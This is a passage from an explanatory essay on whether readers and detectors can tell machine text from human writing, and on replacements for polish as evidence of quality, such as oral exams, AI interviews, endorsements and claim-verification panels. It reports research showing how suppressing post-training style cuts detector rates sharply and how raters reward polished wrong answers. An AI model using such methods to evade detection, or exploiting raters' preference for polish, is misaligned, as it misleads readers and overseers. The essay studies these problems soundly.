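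| Milička and colleagues | 254 Czech speakers | Pairs of short passages | 55% correct, 65% with feedback |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 people who work with language models | Mostly pairs, in nine languages | 88% correct |

Subject knowledge and long experience of marking essays don't seem to substitute for knowing how chatbots write. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine texts and 64% of human ones. In another, experienced peer reviewers struggled to tell real abstracts on shoulder and elbow surgery from machine-written ones. Lecturers and peer reviewers are the people who most often have to decide whether a student or colleague has used a chatbot.

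### Whether the cues last

A reader's ability to recognise machine style can fail suddenly when a new model appears. One of the five frequent users in Russell and colleagues' study caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles and all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, which OpenAI released during the study. This reader had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. The other four still caught at least 90% of the o1-pro articles, so a group of readers with different habits may be more reliable than any one of them.

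Some cues point strongly to a particular model. According to WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, researchers found that ChatGPT used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. But such a word helps readers only when it appears, and the next model may not use it as often. The University of Western Australia's *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* warns that a giveaway can stop working within months.

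*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) examines which cues hold up more generally. The researchers measured 284 features of texts by people and by 30 models, across ten types of text such as news, reviews and stories. They trained a program to recognise machine writing from these features alone, then tested it on models and types of text it hadn't seen. Most features were useful only for some models or types of text. Lexical richness, meaning how varied a text's vocabulary is, was the only one that remained a good guide throughout.

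The program's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.83 when it had seen every model family and type of text to 0.60 when both were new to it. The drop was mainly because its cut-off between human and machine text was now in the wrong place. It still rated a machine text as more machine-like than a human one about 95% of the time. Readers may have the same problem when they have only one text, because they need to know how machine-like a person's writing can sound and can't just pick the more machine-like of two. Readers also can't measure 284 features, so the program's results are probably better evidence of what is in the text than of what people can use.

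Machine style comes largely from how developers train chatbots. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares raw models with the same models after post-training, the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant and usually include preference training. When both continued the same openings, Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts and 9.2% of the raw models'. Developers may have created the machine style partly by training models on what raters like, although the study doesn't separate preference training from the rest of post-training.

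Developers can also remove the style that training adds. Anand and colleagues suppressed much of it in most of the 11 models they tested, and for eight of them Pangram's detection rate fell by between 73 and 98 percentage points. They report that the text stayed relevant and coherent. Removing the style does not make a model's claims more accurate, so readers who had learned to distrust the style would lose that warning while the errors remained.

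In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 professional writers, nearly all from leading creative writing programmes, and three language models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. The writers then compared the passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from a prompt containing representative examples, the writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained models further on each author's complete works, the writers preferred the machine passage 62% of the time. In interviews afterwards, many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and some doubted their own expertise. The experiment measured which passages the writers preferred, not whether they could tell who had written them, but a writer who dismisses machine prose as bad prose assumes that the two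 go together.

Human writers change as well. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracked 14,484 common English words in scientific papers and found that, after language models arrived, slightly over a thousand became more common, such as "underscore", or less common, such as "good" and "happen". But *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline in research abstracts after March and April 2024, around the time researchers identified them as signs of machine writing. Authors who knew this had probably started to avoid or delete them.

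Meanwhile, people may be picking up the machines' vocabulary. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise in words associated with AI in unscripted speech since 2022, although some of these words may have been becoming more common anyway. A word becomes weaker evidence of machine writing as it disappears from some machine-assisted text and spreads among people who never used a chatbot. People hiding a chatbot's help have the most reason to remove the well-known giveaways, so readers who rely on them will increasingly catch people who didn't bother to remove them or who wrote the text themselves.

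### What suspicion costs accurate machine text

Readers often think less of a text once they learn that a machine wrote it, which is a mistake if the text is accurate. Dibia cites 13 experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust, even among people who already suspected it. In an older experiment on news, readers rated the same articles more favourably when they believed that a person, rather than a computer, had written them.

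Labelling text as AI-generated doesn't always affect how people judge it. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and Yang that put an "AI-generated" label on both machine-written misinformation and real human writing. The label had no significant effect on how accurate or credible people found either.

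Labels can also affect judgements of bad text more than judgements of good text. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that people should keep doing something because they always have. People had written all the comments with some AI assistance, but participants saw them with different labels or none.

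Sound comments scored about 3.8 whatever the label. Fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label and 2.53 with an AI label, but 3.35 when the label said that a person had written them. The human label made readers less critical, and they also spent less time on the comments, while the AI label didn't make them more critical than they were without one. Nahar and colleagues had given everyone a short introduction to fallacies, which may have made them more alert than ordinary readers. Even so, the result suggests that relying on style to decide what to check is risky, because readers may be less critical of machine text they take for human than they would be if they hadn't thought about authorship.

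Most everyday text has no label, so Joos and colleagues tested how readers judge unlabelled posts. In their experiment, published in November 2026, 214 LinkedIn users each rated four posts for trustworthiness and transparency. One was a real post from before 2020, and a language model had rewritten the other three. The researchers expected the rewritten posts to score higher because they were clearer, but found no detectable difference. The average gap in trustworthiness was 0.02 points on a five-point scale, and the data rule out a gap much larger than 0.1 points.

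The participants then said which posts they thought AI had altered. They were right 49.1% of the time, wrong 37.7% of the time, and otherwise said they didn't know. Joos and colleagues describe this as near chance, but participants could tell original posts from rewritten ones to some extent. They called 67% of the original posts human and only 43% of the rewritten ones, though they didn't distinguish them well enough to affect the average ratings. The overall accuracy understates their ability because three quarters of the posts were rewritten and participants tended to assume that a person had written each post.

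Participants who said they had judged posts by whether they sounded like AI rated the rewritten ones slightly lower. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that readers discount machine text when they are looking for it and otherwise treat it like any other text.

The researchers told the model to add a new idea to some posts to make them more engaging. Readers rated these posts about 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the model had merely refined, even though no author had checked the added material. This is more worrying than the overall lack of an effect, because readers who had learned to distrust easily produced polish should not find a post more trustworthy when a machine has made part of it up. The experiment used only six original posts, so the size of this effect could easily differ elsewhere.

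### Who gets wrongly suspected

Even skilled readers will wrongly accuse many people if most writers did not use a chatbot. If chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, readers as accurate as the frequent chatbot users in Russell and colleagues' study would catch 93 of them and wrongly accuse about 30 people, so about a quarter of their accusations would be false. Readers as accurate as the study's four participants without that experience would catch 57 and wrongly accuse about 470 people, so almost nine in ten of their accusations would be false.

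These mistakes will affect some writers more than others. The inexperienced readers took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of a machine, so anyone who writes formally risks being mistaken for one. In Dibia's sample, all six accusations against computer security books were about study guides for professional exams, which are formulaic because they have to follow a published list of topics.

Most of the evidence on people writing in a second language comes from detection software. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven early detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers wrote for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as machine-written, but they were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The flagged essays tended to use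 more predictable wording, which is common in machine text and in writing by people with a smaller vocabulary.

Later detectors vary enormously in how often they wrongly flag human writing. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each paired with a professionally edited version. Across 13 detectors, the share of human-written texts flagged ranged from none to all. The same edits made a text look more machine-like to some detectors and less so to others. A writer who pays an editor to avoid looking careless therefore can't know whether the edits will make an accusation of machine writing more or less likely.

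People and detection software may make different mistakes. A reader could well take a second-language writer's small errors as proof that a person wrote the text, while a detector measures only how predictable the wording is. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that both readers and detectors may mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but describes the evidence as anecdotal.

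### Whether mistakes now look human

Some writers now deliberately make their work less polished. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reports that they are changing their vocabulary, sentence structure and punctuation because good prose can look AI-generated. Hollandbeck (2026), in *Contrariwise*, describes people who add typos to prove that a person wrote the text.

Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, thinks readers are starting to respond as these writers hope. Her earlier research found that people took typos in dating profiles as a sign that the writer was uneducated or didn't care. Hindi (2026) reports that she now says a typo may show the opposite, because the writer took the time to write the message personally. This is her expert impression, not an experimental result. beSpacific's *The Typo Vibe Shift* mentions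 a 2024 study in which customer-service chatbots seemed warmer when they made and corrected errors, but finding a chatbot warm is different from believing that a person wrote the text.

Experiments on authorship give little evidence that readers generally take errors as a sign of human writing. Jakesch and colleagues' participants were slightly more likely to attribute text with errors to a machine, and Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers expected people to write more grammatically than models. Only frequent users of models correctly expected more errors from people. All of this evidence dates from early 2025 or before, so readers' views may have changed since.

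There is better evidence that plain, readable prose seems human. Participants in both studies associated long or fancy words with machines. In the Czech experiment, people without feedback had about eight times the odds of identifying the human text when they also found it easier to read, which suggests that they assumed the more readable text was human. With feedback, the odds ratio fell to about three. Readers who reason this way would attribute a chatbot's plain prose to a person, and the chatbot would benefit from their trust.

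A typo is also a poor signal under Spence's condition, because it is equally easy for an honest writer and a chatbot user to produce. If 30% of human messages and 5% of machine ones contained a typo, seeing one would multiply the odds of a human author by six. Once chatbot users start asking for typos, or adding them by hand, the two percentages converge and readers can no longer infer anything about the author from a typo. Readers who haven't heard of the new convention may still hold it against the writer. The engineer who writes in a third language could then seem careless to one councillor for leaving mistakes in, or seem like a chatbot to another for removing them.

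## What can replace polish as evidence of quality

A good substitute for polish would have to predict quality, be harder to fake than to produce honestly, and be quick enough for a busy reader to use. A deliberate typo, for example, is too easy to fake. Polish was convenient because readers noticed it without extra work, whereas most of its possible replacements require somebody's time or money.

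### Asking people to explain their work

The council could telephone both memo writers and ask where the corrosion was worst. The engineer would answer in seconds, while the consultant would have to bluff. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, describe a similar gap at New York University, where students handed in thoughtful project analyses but many couldn't explain a single decision in them when questioned in class.

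Traditional oral exams take a lot of staff time. Gecker (2026), in *You won’t be able to AI your way through an oral exam*, reports that Chris Schaffer, who teaches biomedical engineering at Cornell, requires each of 70 students to answer questions for 20 minutes several times a semester. Each round takes Schaffer and the teaching assistants more than 23 hours in total. The instructor in *The Conversational Exam* (2026) had close to 60 students and considered individual oral exams impractical, although homework marks no longer meant much because students were pasting the questions into a chatbot and using the automatic grader to correct the answers by trial and error.

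Ipeirotis and Rizakos used AI to both conduct and mark oral exams. Over two semesters, a voice agent asked 73 students about their own projects and a case from the course. Three language models then marked each transcript, read one another's marks and supporting quotations, and revised their own marks. The researchers estimate that a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 at scale, versus about $25 for two human graders.

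It's less clear how well the marks reflect understanding. In the first semester, the three models gave identical marks on 29% of the criteria before they read one another's reasons and on 74% afterwards, but models can agree and still be wrong. The instructor marked the same exams more generously, then accepted most of the models' stricter marks after reading the passages they had quoted. This check was informal, and language models' justifications may be persuasive even when they are wrong. Marks for designing experiments did rise from 1.94 to 2.70 out of 4 after the course spent more class time on the subject, as they should if the exam is valid, but the students were different. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), which studied a typed version of such an exam, found systematic disagreement between AI graders and similarly couldn't establish which of them was right.

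Follow-up questions make rehearsed answers harder to use if students can't predict them. The voice agent was instructed to pick one of eight case studies at random, but it picked the same one in six of its first seven exams. Early students could therefore have told later ones what to prepare. Ipeirotis and Rizakos fixed this by using ordinary code to choose the case. They concede that they can't fully prevent a student from repeating answers that a second AI supplies through an earpiece.

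Speaking fluently is also a kind of polish. One international student found it hard to explain material they knew "under pressure in English". The engineer who writes in a third language would lose the chatbot's help in an oral exam. Live questioning also requires a questioner who can recognise a good answer. The actor who lectured as Dr. Fox impressed people who knew no game theory, and the consultant could probably impress councillors who know nothing about corrosion. The councillors might need to pay another engineer to make the telephone call.

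### Interviews and trial work

Some employers have also returned to in-person interviews. According to Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025), Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought them back for part of their hiring, and a Dallas recruitment firm estimated that its clients' requests for them had risen from 5% to 30% in a year. Remote interviews are easier to fake. SHRM, a professional association for human resources, cites an analysis by the interview platform Fabric that found signs of cheating among 38.5% of candidates in nearly 20,000 interviews. Fabric has a commercial interest in the problem, and some of the candidates it flagged may not have cheated.

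Employers used to choose a few finalists on paper because interviewing everyone was too expensive. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI interview could improve that choice. They advertised four technical jobs, and 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview of 30 to 40 minutes. Some recruiters shortlisted candidates using résumés and an automatic résumé score, while others also saw a report on the AI interview. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen the reports passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the reports and 29% of those chosen without them.

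The true difference could be from about 1 to 34 percentage points. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications for one job, found a 20-point gap that could be due to chance. The reports seem most useful for people with short careers. In older data from the same company, a program was given pairs of candidates and had to pick the one who would pass the final interview. For junior candidates, it was right 62% of the time without the report and 79% with it. For more senior candidates, its accuracy rose only from 78% to 86%. The reports may help partly because the interviews expose false claims. In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill that the AI found no sign of.

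A smooth talker might pass both interviews and still do the job badly. Two of the researchers also have ties to the company that sells the system. A larger experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, which *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises, followed what happened after hiring. It assigned 53,660 job applications to either an AI or a human interviewer, and human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. AI interviews led to more job offers and more new workers staying in the job over the short term. This is good evidence that an AI can replace a human interviewer, but it doesn't show how much either kind of interview improves on a written application.

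AI interviews shift much of the work of screening from employers to applicants. In Aka and colleagues' experiments, about three quarters of the people invited never completed one. The 1,108 who did spent a total of roughly 650 hours on interviews for four advertised positions. Aka and colleagues think completion mostly reflects how much people want a new job, but they also cite an experiment in which requiring an AI-evaluated interview cut the number of people who continued their applications by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were especially likely to drop out. So even an interview that accurately judges the people who take it can drive away some of the applicants the employer most wants.

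A short trial contract tests the work more directly. Galdin suggested to Tuck School of Business that employers could hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. On a $150 coding job, trying three people would mean paying $30 in total to the two who don't get the job. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued a clearly better proposal at about $26, so the trial would cost about as much as such a proposal was worth to them, not counting the employer's time. If the employer can run the code, the trial would be hard to fake, and it wouldn't matter much whether a chatbot wrote the code. But many jobs don't divide this neatly, and the first tenth of a bridge assessment might contain nothing the council could check.

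Even requiring a phone call can limit the number of easy applications. In *Why one food editor is making writers pick up the phone*, Hannah Raskin says she will take story ideas only by phone because she gets so many AI-written emails. A writer can send a hundred emails in an afternoon but can't make a hundred calls, so a call shows at least some interest. The editor still has to answer each call, so this filter suits a small publication better than an employer with thousands of applicants.

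### Track records and newcomers

Past work is much quicker to use than an interview, because the reader can look at a rating or a former employer's name in seconds. It is also hard to fake if the reviews are real. But newcomers have no past work to show.

Suppose 60% of workers with good reviews would do a job well, as would 30% of those with none. If a well-written proposal multiplies the odds of good work by four, it raises an unreviewed worker's chance from 30% to 63%, slightly above the 60% for a reviewed worker with an uninformative proposal. If proposals stop being informative, the unreviewed worker's chance stays at 30%, so even an able worker without reviews keeps losing jobs to reviewed workers and can't earn a first review.

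A recommendation can give a newcomer the start of a track record. In Knowledge at Wharton, the economist Judd Kessler describes an experiment in which he and Sara Heller gave randomly selected young people a short letter from their summer job supervisor. Access to the letter raised employment by 4.5% over the next year and earnings by 4.9% over four years. The experiment shows that employers respond to such letters, but not whether the letters led them to hire better workers. It doesn't matter if a chatbot writes the letter, as long as the supervisor stands behind it and would be embarrassed to have recommended someone bad.

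Kessler also expects job-seekers to rely more on meeting people, and told Gioino (2026), in *AI killed the cover letter*, that having coffee with a firm's employees shows real interest because the applicant can't spend that hour on another firm. But incompetent applicants can do this as easily as competent ones. It is also harder for people who live far away, have children to look after, or don't know whom to invite. These meetings may show interest quite well, but using them to judge competence mostly favours people who already have connections.

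In scientific publishing, arXiv, a large preprint archive for physics, mathematics and computer science, has made a similar change. First-time submitters used to need only an email address from a recognised institution. Since 21 January 2026, they have needed an endorsement from an established author in the field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Data & Society reports that the archive received a record 26,000 submissions in September 2025, and that the surge came mainly from new submitters. The new rule therefore targets the main source of the surge, but it also makes posting harder for honest newcomers.

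Endorsement is evidence of a paper's quality only if the endorser knows the work and has something to lose by approving nonsense. The researcher Monperrus gets many endorsement requests from strangers and starts by asking for a verified LinkedIn profile. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it confirms who the author is, not whether the paper is good. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher complains that arXiv's endorsement system excludes outsiders and proposes a provisional route in which arXiv itself reviews the work. According to the letter, arXiv replied that it couldn't make exceptions. One person's account is little evidence of how many able people the rule keeps out.

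Penalties can make careless work riskier without favouring people who have connections. arXiv now suspends authors for a year if their papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references, according to CERN Courier (2026). This should encourage authors to check their references, if arXiv catches enough of those who don't. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) doubt that it can do so at scale. Even perfect enforcement wouldn't stop fluent papers with false claims and real references, as The Next Web points out. Real references would then show that somebody had checked whether the sources exist, which is a much lower standard than checking their contents.

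### Recovering the evidence without the writing

A substitute for writing can tell readers what they need to know without providing much of what made writing worthwhile. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour point out that an oral exam can show whether a student understands a subject, but it doesn't give the student practice in constructing and revising an argument. A chatbot that teaches by asking questions could help the student learn, but it wouldn't show what the student can do alone.

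They expect institutions to repair the loss of evidence before the loss of learning, because teachers and employers notice at once when they can't judge the people in front of them. Learning is lost more slowly, and mainly by beginners, who have less say. Hospitals, for example, are adopting AI systems that write up doctors' notes. This saves time, but besides recording what happened, writing notes can make trainees put the evidence together and commit to a diagnosis. An accurate machine-written note doesn't replace that practice.

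Instructors can keep written work and use conversation as evidence of what students understand. Gecker reports that Emily Hammer at the University of Pennsylvania pairs oral exams with written papers, while Schaffer at Cornell still requires written problem sets but no longer marks them. This takes more work than replacing writing with conversation, and students could still have a chatbot write the paper and then study it carefully enough to answer questions, which would teach them the subject but not how to write about it.

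Sometimes we have to choose which purpose of a qualification to keep. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour discuss a proposal to award mathematics PhDs mainly for demonstrated expertise, even if AI produced the results in the thesis. Students would still have to learn the subject and defend their understanding, but the degree would no longer certify that they had made an original discovery. That might be a sensible trade, but supporters of the old degree could reasonably object that its main purpose was to certify such discoveries.

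Checking how somebody worked can also take so much effort that institutions stop doing it. A journal could ask for drafts and question every author, but Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour worry that it might judge only the finished paper because that takes less effort, then come to believe that the process never mattered. On the output view, this is an improvement if the papers are good. But a journal that can't tell good papers from merely polished ones has given up one source of evidence and still needs another.

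### A display of verified claims

People who ask a chatbot a question usually can't interview an author, but software could check the answer for them. Zhang and colleagues tested how people respond to such a check. They recruited 81 people online and asked each to rate three short academic summaries, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). They excluded anyone who claimed expertise in these topics. One summary had no label, one had a "Made with AI" banner, and one had a panel that listed sources and showed how many of the summary's claims were verified, such as 5 out of 5.

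| What readers saw | Average rating of fabricated text | Average rating of true text | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a label, readers rated fabricated and true texts about the same. The p-value was .43, meaning that if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear 43% of the time. This implies a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so readers may have been slightly able to tell the texts apart, but any real difference in ratings would be much smaller than the gap with the panel.

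However, the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the topics differed. The only true text without a label was about quantum computing, while the fabricated ones were about silk and matcha. If people find quantum computing harder to believe, the comparison would understate their ability to recognise true text. This could also explain why true texts scored higher with the AI banner than without a label, the opposite of the penalty that Zhang and colleagues expected. The researchers acknowledge that the panel's low score for fabrications came entirely from the matcha text.

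More importantly, the panel was always correct because the researchers gave every true text a high score and every fabricated one a zero. Their experiment therefore shows that people will follow a panel, but it doesn't test whether anyone can build a reliable one. They describe the result as an upper bound on what such a display could achieve.

They tested a working version separately. GPT-4o mini answered 200 questions, 150 of them designed to attract common misconceptions and 50 about recent events. A program split each answer into claims, searched the web for each claim, and gave more weight to government sites and Wikipedia than to Reddit. It also had the model answer each question five times and compared the ten possible pairs of answers. In simplified form, the final score was

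score = (share of pairs that don't contradict each other) × (density of evidence)

where the density of evidence runs from 0 to 1, and rises as more relevant sources turn up. If every pair of answers is contradictory, the score is zero however many sources the program finds.

The researchers measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. Density of evidence alone scored 0.47, no better than chance, while consistency alone scored 0.60 and the combined score reached 0.54. Consistency reached 0.92 on questions about recent events, but only three of those 50 answers were marked wrong, and the model that marked them had no reference answers.

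Density probably failed partly because popular misconceptions appear on many websites. The program also checked only whether a search result contained the claim's capitalised words, not whether it supported the claim, so a page debunking a myth about Napoleon could count as evidence for the myth. A system that compared meanings might do much better. Checking for consistency won't catch a mistake that the chatbot repeats.

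An unreliable panel could be quite harmful if readers trust it as much as Zhang and colleagues' participants did. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a panel marks 70% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones as verified. Given one right and one wrong answer, the panel would pick the right one 60% of the time, the same as the consistency measure. Of the 66 verified answers, 56 would be right (85%), compared with 24 of the 34 unverified ones (71%). That difference justifies only a small change in confidence. A reader who believed every verified answer and rejected the rest would accept half the chatbot's errors and reject 24 correct answers.

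Such a panel could mislead readers just as polish can, and they might trust it more because it looks like a fact-check. People would also have a reason to manipulate it. Zhang and colleagues mention fake web domains and pages written to attract search engines, and they note that new discoveries would score badly because few sources mention them yet. The check took an average of 17 to 26 seconds per answer, which is fine for a report but slow for a conversation.

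### Changing how raters judge answers

Developers who use ratings to train or test models have more options than ordinary readers, because they choose the raters, decide what to show them and set the pay. They can first give raters evidence about individual claims, such as the fact-checks that helped Zhu and colleagues' raters. The instructor in Ipeirotis and Rizakos' study also changed most of the disputed marks after seeing quotations, although the marks were for a student exam, not a chatbot's answer. Raters need to see what a source says, not just that it exists. Checking only that a source exists would catch the consultant's invented load standard, but it would miss a real standard cited for the wrong kind of bridge.

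Scoring correctness and presentation separately also seems sensible, but two boxes on a form may not be enough, since Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators often merged separate ratings into one impression. It would be safer for one group to check a plain list of the answer's claims and another to judge how well the full answer reads. Developers would then have to keep the two scores apart, because averaging them can rank a wrong answer above a right one. A wrong answer that gets 2 out of 10 for correctness and 10 for presentation averages 6, while a right answer with 8 and 3 averages 5.5. Artificial Analysis' headline rating for business projects mixes the two in this way.

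Raters who know the subject cost more but can notice errors that others miss. Researchers voting on chatbot answers penalised irrelevant references that general users rewarded. But even specialists often don't check citations, so developers should pay them specifically for checking. For a subject such as bridge loads, an hour of one engineer's time may be more useful than two minutes from each of a hundred raters.

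Agreement among raters is a poor test of whether these changes have worked. In Ipeirotis and Rizakos' exams, Gemini remained more lenient than Claude even after the models were given each other's reasons. That difference was visible, and it does little harm if the same models mark every student. But if every rater favors polish, they will agree and the bias won't show.

Developers can measure that bias by showing raters the same content in several styles, as Steyvers and colleagues did with long and short explanations. Averaging the ratings across styles can also correct for the bias. Suppose a polished wrong answer gets 7 out of 10 and a plain right one gets 6. The developer then adds a plain version of the wrong answer and a polished version of the right one, which other raters score 4 and 9. Averaged over both styles, the right answer scores 7.5 and the wrong one 5.5.

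This doubles the number of ratings, and the rewriting can introduce errors, as it did in the physics question about the carts. Someone has to check that the two versions make the same claims, which is easier than finding out whether the claims are true. Restyling also can't help raters who have no idea which answer is right. If they give both polished versions 7 and both plain versions 4, the two answers will have equal averages. The developer will at least know that these ratings contain no information about correctness, and can send the question to someone who can check it.
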